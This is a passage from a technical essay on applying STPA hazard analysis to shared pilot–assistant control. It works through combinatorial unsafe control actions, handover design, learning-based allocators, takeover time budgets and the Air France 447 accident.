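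These provide-or-withhold statements cover the first two types of unsafe control action, so Kopeikin and colleagues call them Type 1–2. Each controller either provides or withholds each action, so n controllers with m actions each have 2ⁿᵐ possible combinations. An analyst who considers each controller separately has only 2nm entries to check.

| Controllers (n) | Actions open to each (m) | Separate entries (2nm) | Combinations (2ⁿᵐ) |
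|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 8 | 16 |
| 3 | 2 | 12 | 64 |
| 3 | 3 | 18 | 512 |
| 5 | 4 | 40 | 1,048,576 |

A second pilot with the same two actions would raise the number of combinations in the cockpit from 16 to 64. These figures are for a single context, and the analyst may have to repeat the exercise for others.

### The sixteen combinations in the cockpit

Take the illustrative aircraft that has to leave its level before the crossing point. Assume that the descent is clear of the ground along the present route, that one step down of 2,000 feet leads to a free level, and that every available detour still crosses the other aircraft's path. Assume also that whoever acts does so in good time. The combinations then sort as follows:

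| | Assistant does neither | Assistant changes route only | Assistant starts descent only | Assistant does both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Pilot does neither** | Unsafe | Unsafe | Safe | Depends on ground |
| **Pilot changes route only** | Unsafe | Unsafe | Depends on ground | Depends on ground |
| **Pilot starts descent only** | Safe | Depends on ground | Depends on autopilot | Depends on ground and autopilot |
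| **Pilot does both** | Depends on ground | Depends on ground | Depends on ground and autopilot | Depends on ground and autopilot |

Four combinations are unsafe, two are safe, and the other ten are unsafe only in a stated context. "Depends on ground" means the combination is unsafe if the new route crosses ground too high for the descent. "Depends on autopilot" means it is unsafe if the autopilot carries out both descent commands and traffic is flying at the level where the aircraft would end up.

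The four unsafe cells are gaps. A gap is a hazard in which no controller performs a function that the situation requires. Whether anybody changes the route makes no difference, so the analyst can merge the four cells into one statement, just as Thomas merges rows:

> In this illustrative gap, neither the pilot nor the assistant starts the descent when air traffic control has told the aircraft to leave its level before a point where another aircraft will cross at that level. The hazard is that the aircraft comes too close to other traffic.

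An overlap is a hazard in which two controllers perform the same function at once. The four cells in which the pilot and the assistant both start the descent are candidates, and this is how the danger could arise in any of them:

As an example of overlap, suppose the pilot and the assistant each command a descent of 2,000 feet while another aircraft is flying 4,000 feet below. The autopilot adds the two commands together and descends 4,000 feet. The resulting hazard is that the aircraft comes too close to other traffic.

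Either command would be correct without the other. An analyst who checked the pilot's actions and the assistant's actions separately would judge "starts the descent when it is due" to be safe for each, and would miss the 4,000 feet that results from the two commands together. The remedy also has to take both commands into account. An autopilot that rejects the second command as a duplicate would remove this particular hazard while still letting either the pilot or the assistant start the descent.

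Some of the cells that depend on the ground are neither gaps nor overlaps. If the pilot changes the route and the assistant starts the descent, each function has one controller, but the aircraft can still be too low over a ridge. Kopeikin lists transfers and mismatches in authority, along with gaps and overlaps, as the problems the procedure considers systematically. A mismatch could produce this hazard, for example if the controller with authority over the descent has no authority over the route that the descent must fit.

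None of the sixteen cells includes the allocation, meaning which controller holds each function. The ordinary context table had to include it because that table left out the other controller's behaviour. Once the analyst lists what both controllers do, the allocation no longer affects whether the result is hazardous. For example, if neither controller starts the descent, the two aircraft converge regardless of which one was supposed to start it. The analyst still needs the allocation to explain why neither controller acted and to decide which one must do so in future.

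This also means that the design rules from the previous step don't shorten the list by themselves. Under one of those rules, the pilot and the assistant never both hold the descent function. The four cells in which they both start the descent remain, because the pilot may press the button without holding the function. Only an interlock that blocks one of the commands would justify crossing those cells out.

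The sorting can change completely in another situation. Suppose that no descent is due and another aircraft is flying just below. All twelve combinations that include a descent become unsafe, and the four without one, which were unsafe before, become safe provided that any new route is clear of traffic at the present level.

Which combinations of actions are unsafe also depends on the process being shared. In the cockpit, one controller is enough to start a descent, and it may be a problem if a second one also acts. Bishop's 2024 thesis, *System-Theoretic Process Analysis of a Novel Airborne Laser Communication System*, applies STPA-Teaming to aircraft that communicate by laser. The aircraft have to coordinate to set up and maintain each link, which requires a clear line of sight and precise pointing. If only one aircraft acts, that would presumably count as a gap, because pointing a laser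 at a partner that isn't pointing back accomplishes little.

### The order in which actions start and end

The grid shows who acts but not when. Kopeikin and colleagues handle timing and duration, the other two types of unsafe control action, with a second set of statements that they call Type 3–4. S(u) stands for the start of an action and E(u) for its end. Their table has eight rows, of which they print the first three and the last, and the pattern supplies the others:

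| Row | c₁ does this first | c₂ does this afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | S(u₁) | S(u₂) |
| 2 | S(u₁) | E(u₂) |
| 3 | E(u₁) | S(u₂) |
| 4 | E(u₁) | E(u₂) |
| 5 | S(u₂) | S(u₁) |
| 6 | S(u₂) | E(u₁) |
| 7 | E(u₂) | S(u₁) |
| 8 | E(u₂) | E(u₁) |

Row 3, for example, is "c₁ ends u₁ before c₂ starts u₂", and the analyst again adds a context and a hazard. There are eight rows because the controllers can divide the two actions between them in two ways, and each can either start or end its action.

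In every row c₁ goes first, but a pilot and an assistant are not interchangeable, so the cockpit analysis needs another eight rows with c₂ first. These rows all pair different actions, but two controllers can also start and end the same action at different times, as when the assistant stops descending before the pilot takes over the descent. These cases add sixteen more rows, for a total of 32 orderings, or 4n(n − 1)m² in general. With three controllers there would be 96. The number of orderings grows much more slowly than the number of provide-or-withhold combinations, but only because each row covers just two events, so no single row can describe a danger that depends on the order of three.

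The analyst can often strike out some of these rows. Changing the route is a single command, like the drone operator's approval, so it starts and ends at the same moment. This cuts the sixteen rows for one route change and one descent to eight. These rows cover four sequences, each listed once with the pilot changing the route and the assistant descending, and once with the roles swapped.

| Sequence | Context in which it is unsafe (illustrative) |
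|---|---|
| Route change, then start of descent | The new route crosses ground too high for the planned descent |
| Start of descent, then route change | The old route leads towards high ground that the new route avoids |
| Route change, then end of descent | The turn takes the aircraft over high ground while it is still descending |
| End of descent, then route change | The aircraft has levelled off below the height of the ground ahead, and the turn is still to come |

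The second sequence gives an ordering hazard in which both controllers do what the situation requires:

The order in which two controllers act can create a hazard. For example, an aircraft's current route may cross high ground that a new route would avoid. If the assistant starts the descent before the pilot changes the route, the aircraft could come too close to terrain.

The pilot's turn and the assistant's descent both take place and are both needed, so a list of who acted would show nothing wrong. Ordinary STPA could express the problem as "the assistant starts the descent too early, before the aircraft has turned away from high ground", but the analyst would have to think of the pilot's turn while going through the assistant's actions. The ordering table pairs the two actions automatically.

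Takatsuki, Umeda and colleagues (2023) ran into difficulties when they applied STPA at JAXA, the Japanese space agency, to spacecraft in which several controllers cooperate. In *Methodology for Deriving Countermeasures for a Hazard in a System*, they proposed combining STPA with event sequence diagrams, which set out events in the order they happen. Unlike the pairwise table, a diagram can follow a sequence of five or ten events, but it covers only the sequences that somebody thought to draw. For the cockpit, an analyst could reasonably use the table to find suspicious pairs and then draw the longer sequences around them.

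### Keeping the number of combinations down

A million combinations are too many to judge by hand. Kopeikin's procedure uses an algorithm based on abstraction to limit growth in the number of combinations and automate part of the search for unsafe ones. Abstraction means treating many detailed cases as one broader case and returning to the details only where they could change the answer.

The cockpit example shows why this saves so much work. Suppose the analyst first treats the pilot and the assistant as one team and considers only whether anyone changes the route and whether anyone starts the descent, which gives four cases. In the situation with the crossing aircraft, the two cases without a descent are unsafe whatever else happens, and they cover four of the sixteen combinations. With a second pilot on board, the same two judgements would cover eight of the 64 combinations.

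The analyst can then divide "somebody acts" into "one controller acts" and "more than one acts", since overlaps are only possible when more than one acts. Each action now has three possible states (nobody, one, more than one), so two actions give nine cases. The count is still nine with three controllers or with ten, although the full list for ten would contain more than a million cases. The count does grow with the number of actions, m, as 3ᵐ, so five actions would give 243 cases.

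The saving depends on the controllers being interchangeable for the hazard in question. Suppose that in the illustrative cockpit the pilot always gets clearance from air traffic control before changing the route, but the assistant cannot get clearance. The case "one controller changes the route" then covers both a safe action and one that may send the aircraft into other traffic. If the analyst marks the whole case as safe, the abstraction hides a hazard. A careful analyst would therefore check what each controller knows and can do before merging them, and split the case again when the difference matters.

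A computer is well suited to listing combinations and orderings, merging cases by a given rule, and tracking which ones the analyst has examined. Deciding whether a combination is hazardous is harder to automate, because the software needs a model of how the system behaves. *FASR*, a 2026 paper, presents a tool that attempts this for ordinary unsafe control actions. It combines model-based engineering with robustness analysis, which works out how far behaviour can deviate from what the designers expect before the system violates a requirement. According to the paper, people still do most steps of STPA by hand, which takes time and invites mistakes. Systems with changing roles present an additional obstacle, because a formal model of a pilot is much harder to write than one of a brake controller.

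People still have to supply the contexts, and sometimes they lack the information. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) applies three systems-safety methods to an AI coding agent that a leading AI developer uses internally. Because the operational data are not public, the paper takes each method as far as the available information allows and specifies what the developer would have to disclose for the analysis to continue. An outside analyst of a commercial cockpit assistant could have a similar problem. The analyst could list the sixteen combinations from just the names of the controllers and their actions, but would have to know what the autopilot does with a second command to fill in "depends on autopilot".

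Choosing which actions to list is also a matter of judgement, and no algorithm can correct a poor list, because the algorithm starts from it. In the cockpit, "change the route" could mean entering a new route in the navigation system or agreeing to one by radio. If the analyst means only the entry, a pilot who has agreed to a detour but not yet entered it counts as having done nothing. The combination "the pilot does neither and the assistant starts the descent", which is marked safe in the grid, would then include the flight in which the pilot has just accepted a detour over higher ground. Listing "agree to a route" as a separate action would distinguish that flight from the others in the combination, but it would increase the number of combinations from 16 to 64, or to 32 if only the pilot can use the radio.

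## Analysing the handover itself

The allocator changes who may move the aircraft's controls but never moves them itself, so an analyst who examines only the actions of the pilot and the assistant will overlook it. Once the control structure shows the allocator as a controller, "change the allocation" is a control action, and the analyst can look for the contexts in which it is unsafe.

### Six unsafe forms of one action

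The four standard types of unsafe control action cover most of what can go wrong with a handover. For the illustrative cockpit, the list might begin like this:

| Unsafe form | STPA type | Illustrative example |
|---|---|---|
| Not ordered when needed | Not provided | The assistant loses its traffic data while it holds the descent, and the allocator leaves the descent with it |
| Ordered when unsafe | Provided | The allocator returns the descent to a pilot who is busy agreeing to a detour by radio |
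| Too early | Wrong timing | The allocator gives the descent to the assistant before the pilot has entered the new route |
| Too late | Wrong timing | The allocator returns the descent seconds before the aircraft has to leave its level |
| Abandoned halfway | Stopped too soon | The assistant lets go of the descent, the pilot does not confirm, and the allocator drops the request |
| Reversed too often | None by itself | The descent changes hands four times in two minutes as the pilot's measured workload rises and falls |

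Unlike a route change, a handover takes time, so it can stop too soon or last too long. Designers can close the gap in the fifth row by having the assistant keep responsibility for the descent until the pilot confirms. Both may then start the descent during the handover interval, and two descent commands took the illustrative aircraft down 4,000 feet instead of 2,000. The analyst has to examine this interval however the designers arrange it.

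Each of the four moves in the last row may have had a good reason, so an analyst who judges them one at a time will accept them all. The context has to include recent history, as in "the allocator returns the descent to the pilot less than a minute after taking it away", along with who holds the function now, what is due next, and whether the receiver is fit to take over. Fitness is the hardest of these to assess, because an allocator can measure a pilot's heart rate or task performance but not what the pilot has understood.

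Every permitted change can go wrong in these ways, so analysts have reason to ask whether a function has to move at all. *Tools and methods for Human-Autonomy Teaming* (2022) cites four conditions that Debernard set in 1993 for allocating functions dynamically. One is that the demands of the work vary, with phases of underload and overload. If the conditions don't hold, the allocation should be static. If a designer assigns the descent permanently to the pilot, there are no descent handovers to analyse, but the pilot gets less help when busy.

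### Diemert and Weber's extension of STPA

Diemert and Weber's *Hazard Analysis for Self-Adaptive Systems Using System-Theoretic Process Analysis* (2023) approaches the problem from software engineering. A self-adaptive system changes its own behaviour or structure while it runs. It has a managed system, which does the work, and a managing system, which reconfigures it. Diemert and Weber analyse both, whereas most earlier hazard analyses of such systems looked for failures in the managed system and assumed that the managing system would make its changes correctly.

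They leave the first step of STPA unchanged and provide a reference control structure for the second. The analyst builds this structure up in stages from two boxes, one for the managing system and one for the managed system. The managing system follows a common design called MAPE-K. A monitor collects data, an analyser works out whether the system needs to change and generates the options, a planner selects one, and an executor applies it. All four share a store of knowledge, which serves as their process model. Probes carry data up from the managed system and effectors carry changes down to it. The analyst can also add a higher controller that alters the managing system's goals.

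In the illustrative cockpit, the managing system would be the allocator, and its knowledge would include who has the descent task and how busy the pilot is. The monitor, analyser, planner and executor each count as a controller, so each can have its own unsafe control actions.

Before the third step, the analyst classifies each adaptation by how far engineers can show in advance that it is safe. The class sets the minimum the analyst must consider in the third and fourth steps.

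| Type of adaptation | Unsafe actions to consider | Causes to consider |
|---|---|---|
| 0: does not affect safety functions | None specific to the type | A probe or effector disturbs the managed system |
| I: comes from a fixed set of options that are safe in all conditions | The managing system picks or applies an option outside the set | An effector misapplies an option, a probe interferes, or the stored set is corrupt |
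| II: comes from a fixed set, but each option is safe only in certain conditions | The managing system applies an option when its conditions do not hold, or the monitor updates the knowledge late, wrongly or not at all | Probe data are late, wrong or missing, or the stored models are incomplete or inconsistent |
| III: engineers cannot define the options or show them to be safe in advance | As for Type II, and the fail-safe configuration comes late or not at all | As for Type II, and an effector does not apply the fail-safe, or the goals are out of date or in conflict |

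Diemert and Weber tried the method on three systems. One was their own toy water heater, which picks from preset controller settings that are safe only in certain conditions (Type II). They found 8 unsafe control actions and 12 loss scenarios. In one unsafe action, the monitor records a change in the inflow late, so the analyser works from old data and the water may overheat. The other two systems were both Type III. They found 29 unsafe control actions and 33 loss scenarios for a wireless sensor network, and 45 unsafe control actions and 60 loss scenarios for an unmanned underwater vehicle.

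The managing system belongs in the analysis because adaptation can itself cause a hazard, as one scenario for the underwater vehicle shows. A sensor slows down, and the probe reports this correctly, but the stored model of how speed affects the sensor's accuracy is wrong. The analyser therefore picks too high a speed, and the vehicle records bad measurements while carrying out its orders.

The counts show that the method can be applied, but not that it finds more than ordinary STPA would. Its inventors did all three analyses themselves and did not run ordinary STPA for comparison. They also limited each unsafe action to one or two scenarios. The method applies only to MAPE-K designs, and only before the system enters service.

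### When the receiver is a person

The managing system does not reconfigure a person in any of the three examples. When an effector changes a setting on a water heater, the change is complete. A pilot, however, has to notice a message, accept the function and work out what state it is in. "Apply the new allocation" therefore has to become at least three actions (offer, accept and release), each with its own feedback and unsafe forms.

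The classification also changes. A Type I handover must be safe whatever the pilot is doing, which is hard to imagine for the descent. Most handovers back to a pilot are Type II at best, because they are safe only if the pilot is alert, is free to attend and has enough time. Engineers can specify these conditions, but the monitor can only estimate whether they are met.

The Type III entries assume a fail-safe configuration, such as a water heater switching itself off. If the illustrative assistant is failing and the pilot does not respond, neither can safely take charge of the descent, and the analyst has to work out which allocation is least bad. This may depend on where the aircraft is. Staying level is sensible above mountains but not in the path of crossing traffic.

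Diemert and Weber also warn that a probe can harm what it measures, for example by making so many network requests that a controller runs short of processor time. Similarly, repeatedly asking a busy pilot to rate their workload could add to that workload.

### A learning algorithm as the allocator

An airliner with one pilot has no second pilot to take over tasks, so its designers have a strong reason to want an automatic allocator. Luo, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *A dynamic function allocation method for single pilot operations in commercial aircraft*, propose one that learns. It is meant to raise the level of automation when the pilot's workload is high and lower it when the workload is low, so that the pilot stays aware of the situation. Its main input is a prediction of how well the pilot and the automation will perform together, made by a Bayesian network, a model that links variables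 by probabilities. This prediction determines when a reallocation starts. Luo and colleagues say this allows earlier reallocation than existing triggers, without intruding on the pilot.

The algorithm learns what to change by Q-learning. In the standard form of this method, the algorithm keeps an estimate, Q(s, a), of the long-run reward for taking action a in situation s, and corrects it after every step:

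Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here r is the reward just received, and max Q(s′, a′) is the estimate for the best action in the new situation. α sets how quickly the estimate changes, and γ sets how much weight future rewards get. For an allocator, an action would be a change in the level of automation. Luo and colleagues feed the network's predicted performance into r.

The same prediction thus affects both when the allocator acts and what it learns from acting. In an invented example, the estimate for some reallocation is 0.5, α is 0.1, γ is 0.9 and the best next estimate is 0.6. The network predicts good performance, so r is 0.8 and the estimate rises to 0.584. If the pilot actually did badly and r should have been −0.2, the estimate should have fallen to 0.484. The allocator is now more likely to repeat a bad handover, so an analyst would want to know what measurement,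 independent of the network, could correct the estimate.

The six unsafe forms raise further questions. The allocator may fail to order a handover that the pilot needs if the load comes from something outside the network, such as a medical emergency in the cabin. The rule for low workload is perhaps the most worrying. It gives work to a pilot who seems to have little to do, but a pilot who is half asleep may produce similar readings to one who is relaxed, and is much less fit to take over the descent.

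Acting on a prediction should make late handovers rarer, but will presumably also cause some unnecessary ones. The two workload rules could also trigger each other. The automation takes over tasks, the workload drops, the allocator returns the tasks, and the workload rises again. Whether this happens depends on how far apart the thresholds are and on whether r includes a penalty for switching.

Some costs will not show up in r. *Evaluation of the Display of Cognitive State Feedback* (2017), which considers automation that could move tasks between two pilots, argues that designers need to understand how near-term benefits trade off against long-term costs. Pilots lose manual skill over years, a much longer period than a reward based on predicted performance is likely to capture.

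If the algorithm keeps learning in service, engineers cannot check in advance which allocation it will choose, and its adaptations are Type III. Freezing the learned rules before certification would bring the adaptations closer to Type II. Luo and colleagues tested the method in a low-fidelity simulator, with physiological monitoring and subjective assessments, and concluded that it works. Such a test provides little evidence about the rare and dangerous contexts that matter in a hazard analysis.

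### A time budget for the descent

The analysis needs to define "too late" as a specific time. Suppose the example assistant is responsible for the descent, but a fault prevents it from starting the descent. Unless someone else starts it, the aircraft will be too close to the crossing traffic in 20 seconds.

| Stage (illustrative) | Duration | Seconds since the fault | Seconds since the fault, with the alert 5 seconds late |
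|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant detects the fault | 4 s | 4 | 4 |
| The alert reaches the pilot | 1 s | 5 | 10 |
| The pilot regains the picture | 10 s | 15 | 20 |
| The pilot acts | 3 s | 18 | 23 |
| **Time left** | | **2** | **None (3 short)** |

In the late case, the hazard occurs just as the pilot has worked out what is happening. The alert has to start within 6 seconds of the fault, and even that leaves no margin.

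The 10 seconds for the operator to regain awareness of the situation is the largest and least certain item. Most of the measurements come from cars. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) reviews 100 articles on conditionally automated driving. It defines takeover time as the time from the request to the driver's first conscious input, such as turning the wheel by more than 2 degrees. In a 2019 analysis of 520 cases that it cites, mean takeover times ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds and averaged 2.72 seconds. Data from four vehicle manufacturers, covering 1,143 takeovers, gave an average of 1.14 seconds.

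The illustrative pilot takes 11 seconds from the start of the alert to the first input, which is longer than these driving averages. The averages are better treated as a lower limit on pilots' response times than as an estimate of them, because a driver can turn the wheel before understanding the situation. Liang and colleagues cite a 2013 experiment in which drivers with a 7-second budget responded in 2.89 seconds on average but had low situation awareness. Drivers can also look up and see the obstacle, whereas the pilot has to piece together a clearance, a route and the position of other traffic.

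Pressing an "accept" button promptly is not a good measure of readiness. *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2025) found that drivers with higher situational awareness were faster at immediate reactions, such as activating the mode switch, but that awareness added little to the explanation of takeover time. Immediate reactions and the full takeover may therefore need separate entries in the time budget.

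Averages also obscure the slowest responses, because takeover times typically have a long tail. In the illustrative budget, a pilot who needs 12 seconds instead of 10 to regain situational awareness has no margin left. People may also respond faster in experiments than they would in service. In the simulator study *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (2025), drivers did a memory task while the car drove itself at 100 km/h. The takeover request came 30 to 60 seconds after automated driving began, 7 seconds from a collision site, and the drivers knew what to expect. A pilot hours into a quiet cruise may be much less ready to take over.

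More time is not always better, because drivers may dismiss a very early request as a false alarm. The "too early" row therefore applies to alerts as well. Researchers have recommended budgets of 5 to 15 seconds for drivers. Liang and colleagues calculated that, in ten of the studies, the recommended budget exceeded the takeover time by an average of 6.00 seconds. The illustrative pilot gets 16 seconds from the start of the alert, more than any of these recommendations, but has only 2 seconds to spare. Whether 2 seconds is too little depends mostly on the 10-second estimate, which would need to be tested with pilots in that cockpit.

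The budget also leaves out the time the aircraft takes to respond after the pilot acts. Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, studied 6,206 real-road takeovers from systems that steer and control speed under the driver's supervision. In 2,031 of them, the car was closing on the vehicle ahead when the system disengaged. In 78.5% of those cases, the minimum time to collision was lower in the five seconds after disengagement than in the five seconds before. The median time to resolve the conflict was about 2.1 seconds. An airliner is unlikely to respond faster than a braking car, and even 2.1 seconds would use up the illustrative margin.

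These drivers often reallocated the task themselves. In 65.6% of the takeovers with braking or steering, the driver began to act before the system disengaged, by a median of 0.08 seconds. Pressing the brake both transferred the task to the driver and was the driver's first action in performing it. An analyst who times such a handover from disengagement would miss its beginning.

### Air France 447

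On 1 June 2009, an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris with 228 people on board was cruising at about 35,000 feet. The captain had gone to rest, leaving two co-pilots in the cockpit. According to the *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012) by the BEA, the French accident investigation authority, ice crystals probably blocked the probes that measure airspeed. The measured speeds became inconsistent, and the autopilot disconnected, followed by the automatic thrust control. One co-pilot said "I have the controls" and raised the nose. The aircraft climbed to about 38,000 feet, lost speed and stalled. It hit the Atlantic 4 minutes and 23 seconds after the autopilot disconnected, killing everyone on board.

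The Flight Safety Foundation notes that the flight control system reacted as designed when it rejected the air data and disengaged the autopilot, so an analysis of the managing system alone might have found little wrong with the adaptation. The problem was that the cockpit messages listed consequences, such as the loss of automatic thrust, but none identified the rejected speed measurements as the cause. The co-pilot who was not flying noticed within 11 seconds that the speed readings were gone, but the crew never connected this with the procedure for unreliable airspeed.

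When the crew took over flying, the flight controls also switched to a mode without the usual stall protection, so the aircraft would respond differently to a mistake. A rule that only one function may be handed over at a time would not have helped, because the same bad data had disabled several functions at once.

The continuous stall warning began 46 seconds after the autopilot disconnected, more than twice the illustrative 20 seconds, but the time available depended on what the pilot did. According to the BEA, the aircraft would have stayed practically level without any nose-up or nose-down input, and only moderate corrections in roll were necessary. The pilot's large inputs, which the investigators attributed partly to startle, brought the hazard closer. The illustrative budget assumes that the pilot understands the situation before acting, but here the pilot acted first. An analyst should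 therefore ask what the receiver might do before understanding the situation, and whether that could shorten the time to the hazard.

The accident also included a reversal that nobody ordered. The flight directors, crossbars on the pilots' displays that show where to point the nose, disappeared and came back several times by themselves, whereas the autopilot would stay off until somebody re-engaged it. Four seconds before the continuous stall warning, the bars returned in a mode set for a climb of 1,400 feet per minute. The BEA thought the pilot had probably tried to follow them, and questioned whether they should reappear automatically. Flight directors give guidance but do not fly the aircraft, so an analyst who listed only the autopilot as something that could change hands would have missed this reversal.

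Better handover design might not have saved the flight, since the BEA also criticised the crew's training and neither co-pilot ever mentioned the stall warning. But the questions for an allocator also apply to handovers between people. The co-pilot who was not flying had quickly become the leader without any formal transfer of command. About a minute and a half after the autopilot disconnected, he took priority for his own sidestick, and his colleague took it back almost immediately without saying so. About two minutes later, the flight recorder registered inputs from both sidesticks at once.

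## Tracing causes within the operator and within the assistant

Many of the causes analysts look for in the fourth step of STPA lie inside a controller, either in what the pilot believed or in what the assistant learned during training.

In the illustrative cockpit, the aircraft has to leave its level before the crossing point. If whoever holds the descent does not start it, the unsafe control action is worded the same for the pilot and the assistant, apart from the name of the controller. But the causes have little in common, so the two searches differ greatly.

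### What the pilot believed

Standard STPA has always counted wrong mental models among the causes of unsafe actions, but it gives engineers little help in explaining why a competent person would have one. In *Using STPA to Inform Developmental Product Testing*, Montes (2016) tried to address this by splitting the controller into five parts: the information available, its detection, the process model, the choice of action and its execution. In a 2017 MIT master's thesis, *Engineering for humans*, France judged that no earlier attempt had become both widely accepted and easy to use. France's own model is meant to explain why an unsafe action could have seemed right to the operator at the time. It has three parts: how the operator selects actions, what the operator believes, and how the operator updates those beliefs.

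*STPA Applied to Automotive Automated Parking Assist* (Green, Vernacchia and colleagues, 2016), a joint General Motors and MIT presentation to which France contributed, applies the method to a car that parks itself. The unsafe action is that the driver does not brake when the computer fails to react to an obstacle. Working backwards, the analyst lists what the driver needs to know: whether the parking system is on, whether it is reacting properly, and whether something is in the way. The analyst then looks for false beliefs the driver could hold about each, such as thinking the system is on when it has switched itself off, and for what could explain them. In this case, the driver may not have noticed the change, or may have noticed it but not understood it.

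The last step is the easiest to forget. A driver may know that the system is on, that it has not reacted and that there is an obstacle ahead, yet still not brake. They may not know that the brake works during automatic parking, they may decide to switch the system off instead, or they may still be waiting for it to act. An analyst who looked only for false beliefs about the car and its surroundings could miss all three causes.

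The same questions, applied to the pilot who does not start the descent, might give these answers:

| Part of the model | What the analyst asks | Possible answer (illustrative) |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about the state of the system | Could a mode have changed by itself, or an earlier command have had no effect? | The pilot thinks the assistant still holds the descent |
| Beliefs about how the system behaves | What has the pilot seen it do before, or in other modes? | The assistant used to step in when a descent was late, and the pilot expects it to do so again |
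| Beliefs about the surroundings | What has changed, and what past situation does this resemble? | An aircraft has just passed, and the pilot takes it for the one that air traffic control mentioned |
| Updating of beliefs | Did the pilot notice the change and understand it? | The pilot saw the message "descent manual" and took it to be about the rate of descent |
| Selection of the action | Does the pilot know the action is available? What are the alternatives and the other goals? | The pilot knows the descent is due, but first asks for a later point so that the cabin crew can finish serving hot drinks |

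The cause in each row needs a different remedy. For example, rewording the message would help with the fourth, but not with a pilot who is trying to avoid a spill in the cabin.

Green and colleagues also distinguish a false belief from known ignorance. A driver who wrongly believes there is no pedestrian behind the car has no reason to look, but one who knows they are unsure may check. In the illustrative cockpit, a display that loses contact with the assistant could keep showing "assistant" beside the descent, or it could go blank. The blank field gives the pilot less information, but it is probably safer because it may prompt the pilot to check who is handling the descent.

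France and Thomas (2017), in *Engineering for Humans*, applied the extension to pilots' control of pitch during stall recovery, using scenarios from the Air France 447 accident. Thomas (2020), in *STPA intro*, examines another crash, in which the pilot flying commanded the nose up at low airspeed. The action makes sense only when the analyst adds the pilot's beliefs. The pilot thought that thrust was increasing or soon would, because the automatic throttle would "wake up" by itself, and that both pilots' flight directors were off. The cockpit didn't show the pilot flying the state of the other pilot's flight director, and gave too little information to tell whether the throttle would leave its hold mode. Thomas stresses that this was only one action in a complex accident. In both cases the analysts knew which action had mattered, but an analyst of an unbuilt cockpit has to imagine which action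 might matter.

### How much work the questions make, and where they fit badly

The parking study compared four designs, each of which automated more than the one before. Its counts of unsafe control actions go against the idea that automation takes the human out of the analysis:

| What the car does by itself | Driver's unsafe actions | Computer's unsafe actions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steers | 42 | 5 | 47 |
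| Also brakes | 41 | 13 | 54 |
| Also shifts gear and accelerates | 38 | 28 | 66 |
| Also detects and responds to objects | 44 | 28 | 72 |

The computer's list grew more than fivefold. The driver's list stayed about the same length, but its content changed. When the car took over gear shifting and acceleration, only 30 of the driver's unsafe actions carried over, so an analyst could not have reused the old list unchanged. A count ignores how likely or serious each item is, so the totals don't show that the last design is the most dangerous.

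Tracing so many actions takes time. *A System Safety Assessment of an Unmanned, Solar-Powered Stratospheric Aircraft* (Stoll, 2020) used France's extension for the safety pilot of an aircraft developed by the German Aerospace Center. The thesis shows that someone other than the inventors can apply the method, and the analysis led to recommendations for design, operation and training. But the scenarios explaining six unsafe actions fill about twenty pages, so an analyst who wanted the same depth for every allocation would need to choose the actions carefully.

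Changing roles also make the model itself harder to apply. *A Hazard Analysis Approach for Automated Driving Shared Control* (2024) points out that France's extension puts the human at the top of the control structure, which suits a human who supervises the automation. In the illustrative cockpit, the pilot is sometimes a supervisor, sometimes a peer, and during an escape manoeuvre perhaps a subordinate. The analyst can still ask France's questions wherever the pilot stands in the diagram, but the row on beliefs about the system's state has to include the pilot's current rank, since a pilot who wrongly believes that the assistant has priority may not take a correct action.

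### Templates for engineers without human-factors training

Questions are only useful to an analyst who can think of realistic answers. In *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of Sociotechnical Systems*, also an MIT master's thesis, Harrington (2025) observes that engineers often expect to spot flaws in human-machine design because they are human themselves, but that experience has not supported this expectation. Specialists are also scarce. Harrington counts only 15 US universities with an undergraduate human-factors degree registered with the field's professional society.

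Harrington therefore offers templates that an engineer can fill in. They build on a procedure that, according to *STPA Scenarios New Approach* (Thomas, 2024), has been tested for eight years. For every unsafe control action, the analyst writes four general scenarios and then looks for specific causes under each. In one scenario, the controller acted unsafely even though the feedback correctly showed the situation. In another, the feedback did not adequately show the situation. Harrington's example is a regulator, the US Food and Drug Administration, that does not audit a manufacturer whose devices perform below standard. Either the regulator did not audit even though performance reports showed the problem, or the reports did not show it.

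For the illustrative pilot, the two scenarios come out like this:

| Template | Filled in for the pilot (illustrative) |
|---|---|
| Correct feedback, unsafe action | The pilot does not start the descent when it is due. The display correctly showed that it was due and that the pilot held it. |
| Inadequate feedback, unsafe action | The pilot does not start the descent when it is due. The display did not adequately show that it was due, or who held it. |

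An analyst can write these sentences without knowing any psychology. The first is more useful because engineers naturally respond to a pilot who does nothing by improving the display, and this scenario assumes that the display was right. The engineer then has to consider workload, habit, competing goals and the other matters France's questions raise. The two scenarios can be hard to tell apart. A correct message in small type at the edge of the screen could go under either heading, but this does little harm as long as the analyst includes it under one of them.

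Harrington also extends the analysis to the levels above the operator, which France does not. In 2017 a nurse in a Tennessee hospital gave a patient vecuronium instead of the sedative Versed before a scan, and the patient died. The unit was understaffed, and the nurse, who moved between departments as needed, had less experience in radiology than a specialist. Engineers had analysed the drug-dispensing cabinet and the nurse had years of training, but nobody had given the same attention to the conditions in which the nurse used the cabinet. In the illustrative cockpit, the equivalent would be an airline whose simulator sessions never include an assistant that hands the descent back late.

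Harrington applied the templates to the US system for monitoring over-the-counter diagnostic tests and compared the resulting scenarios with those from an earlier analysis. That system consists largely of organisations exchanging reports. The templates ought to work for a pilot with twenty seconds to take over a descent, since the logic is the same, but the case study did not test them in that situation.

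### Borrowing a model of the mind or a list of errors

Analysts can also supply the missing psychology by adopting an existing model from psychology and reliability engineering. STPA-Cog joins STPA to a cognitive model of the operator. *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human–Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* (Zhang, Xu and Guedes Soares, 2025) combines it with IDAC, a model first developed for crews in nuclear control rooms. IDAC treats the operator as part of a crew and divides the operator's response into taking in information, deciding and acting. The analyst then works out at which stage an unsafe action could have begun.

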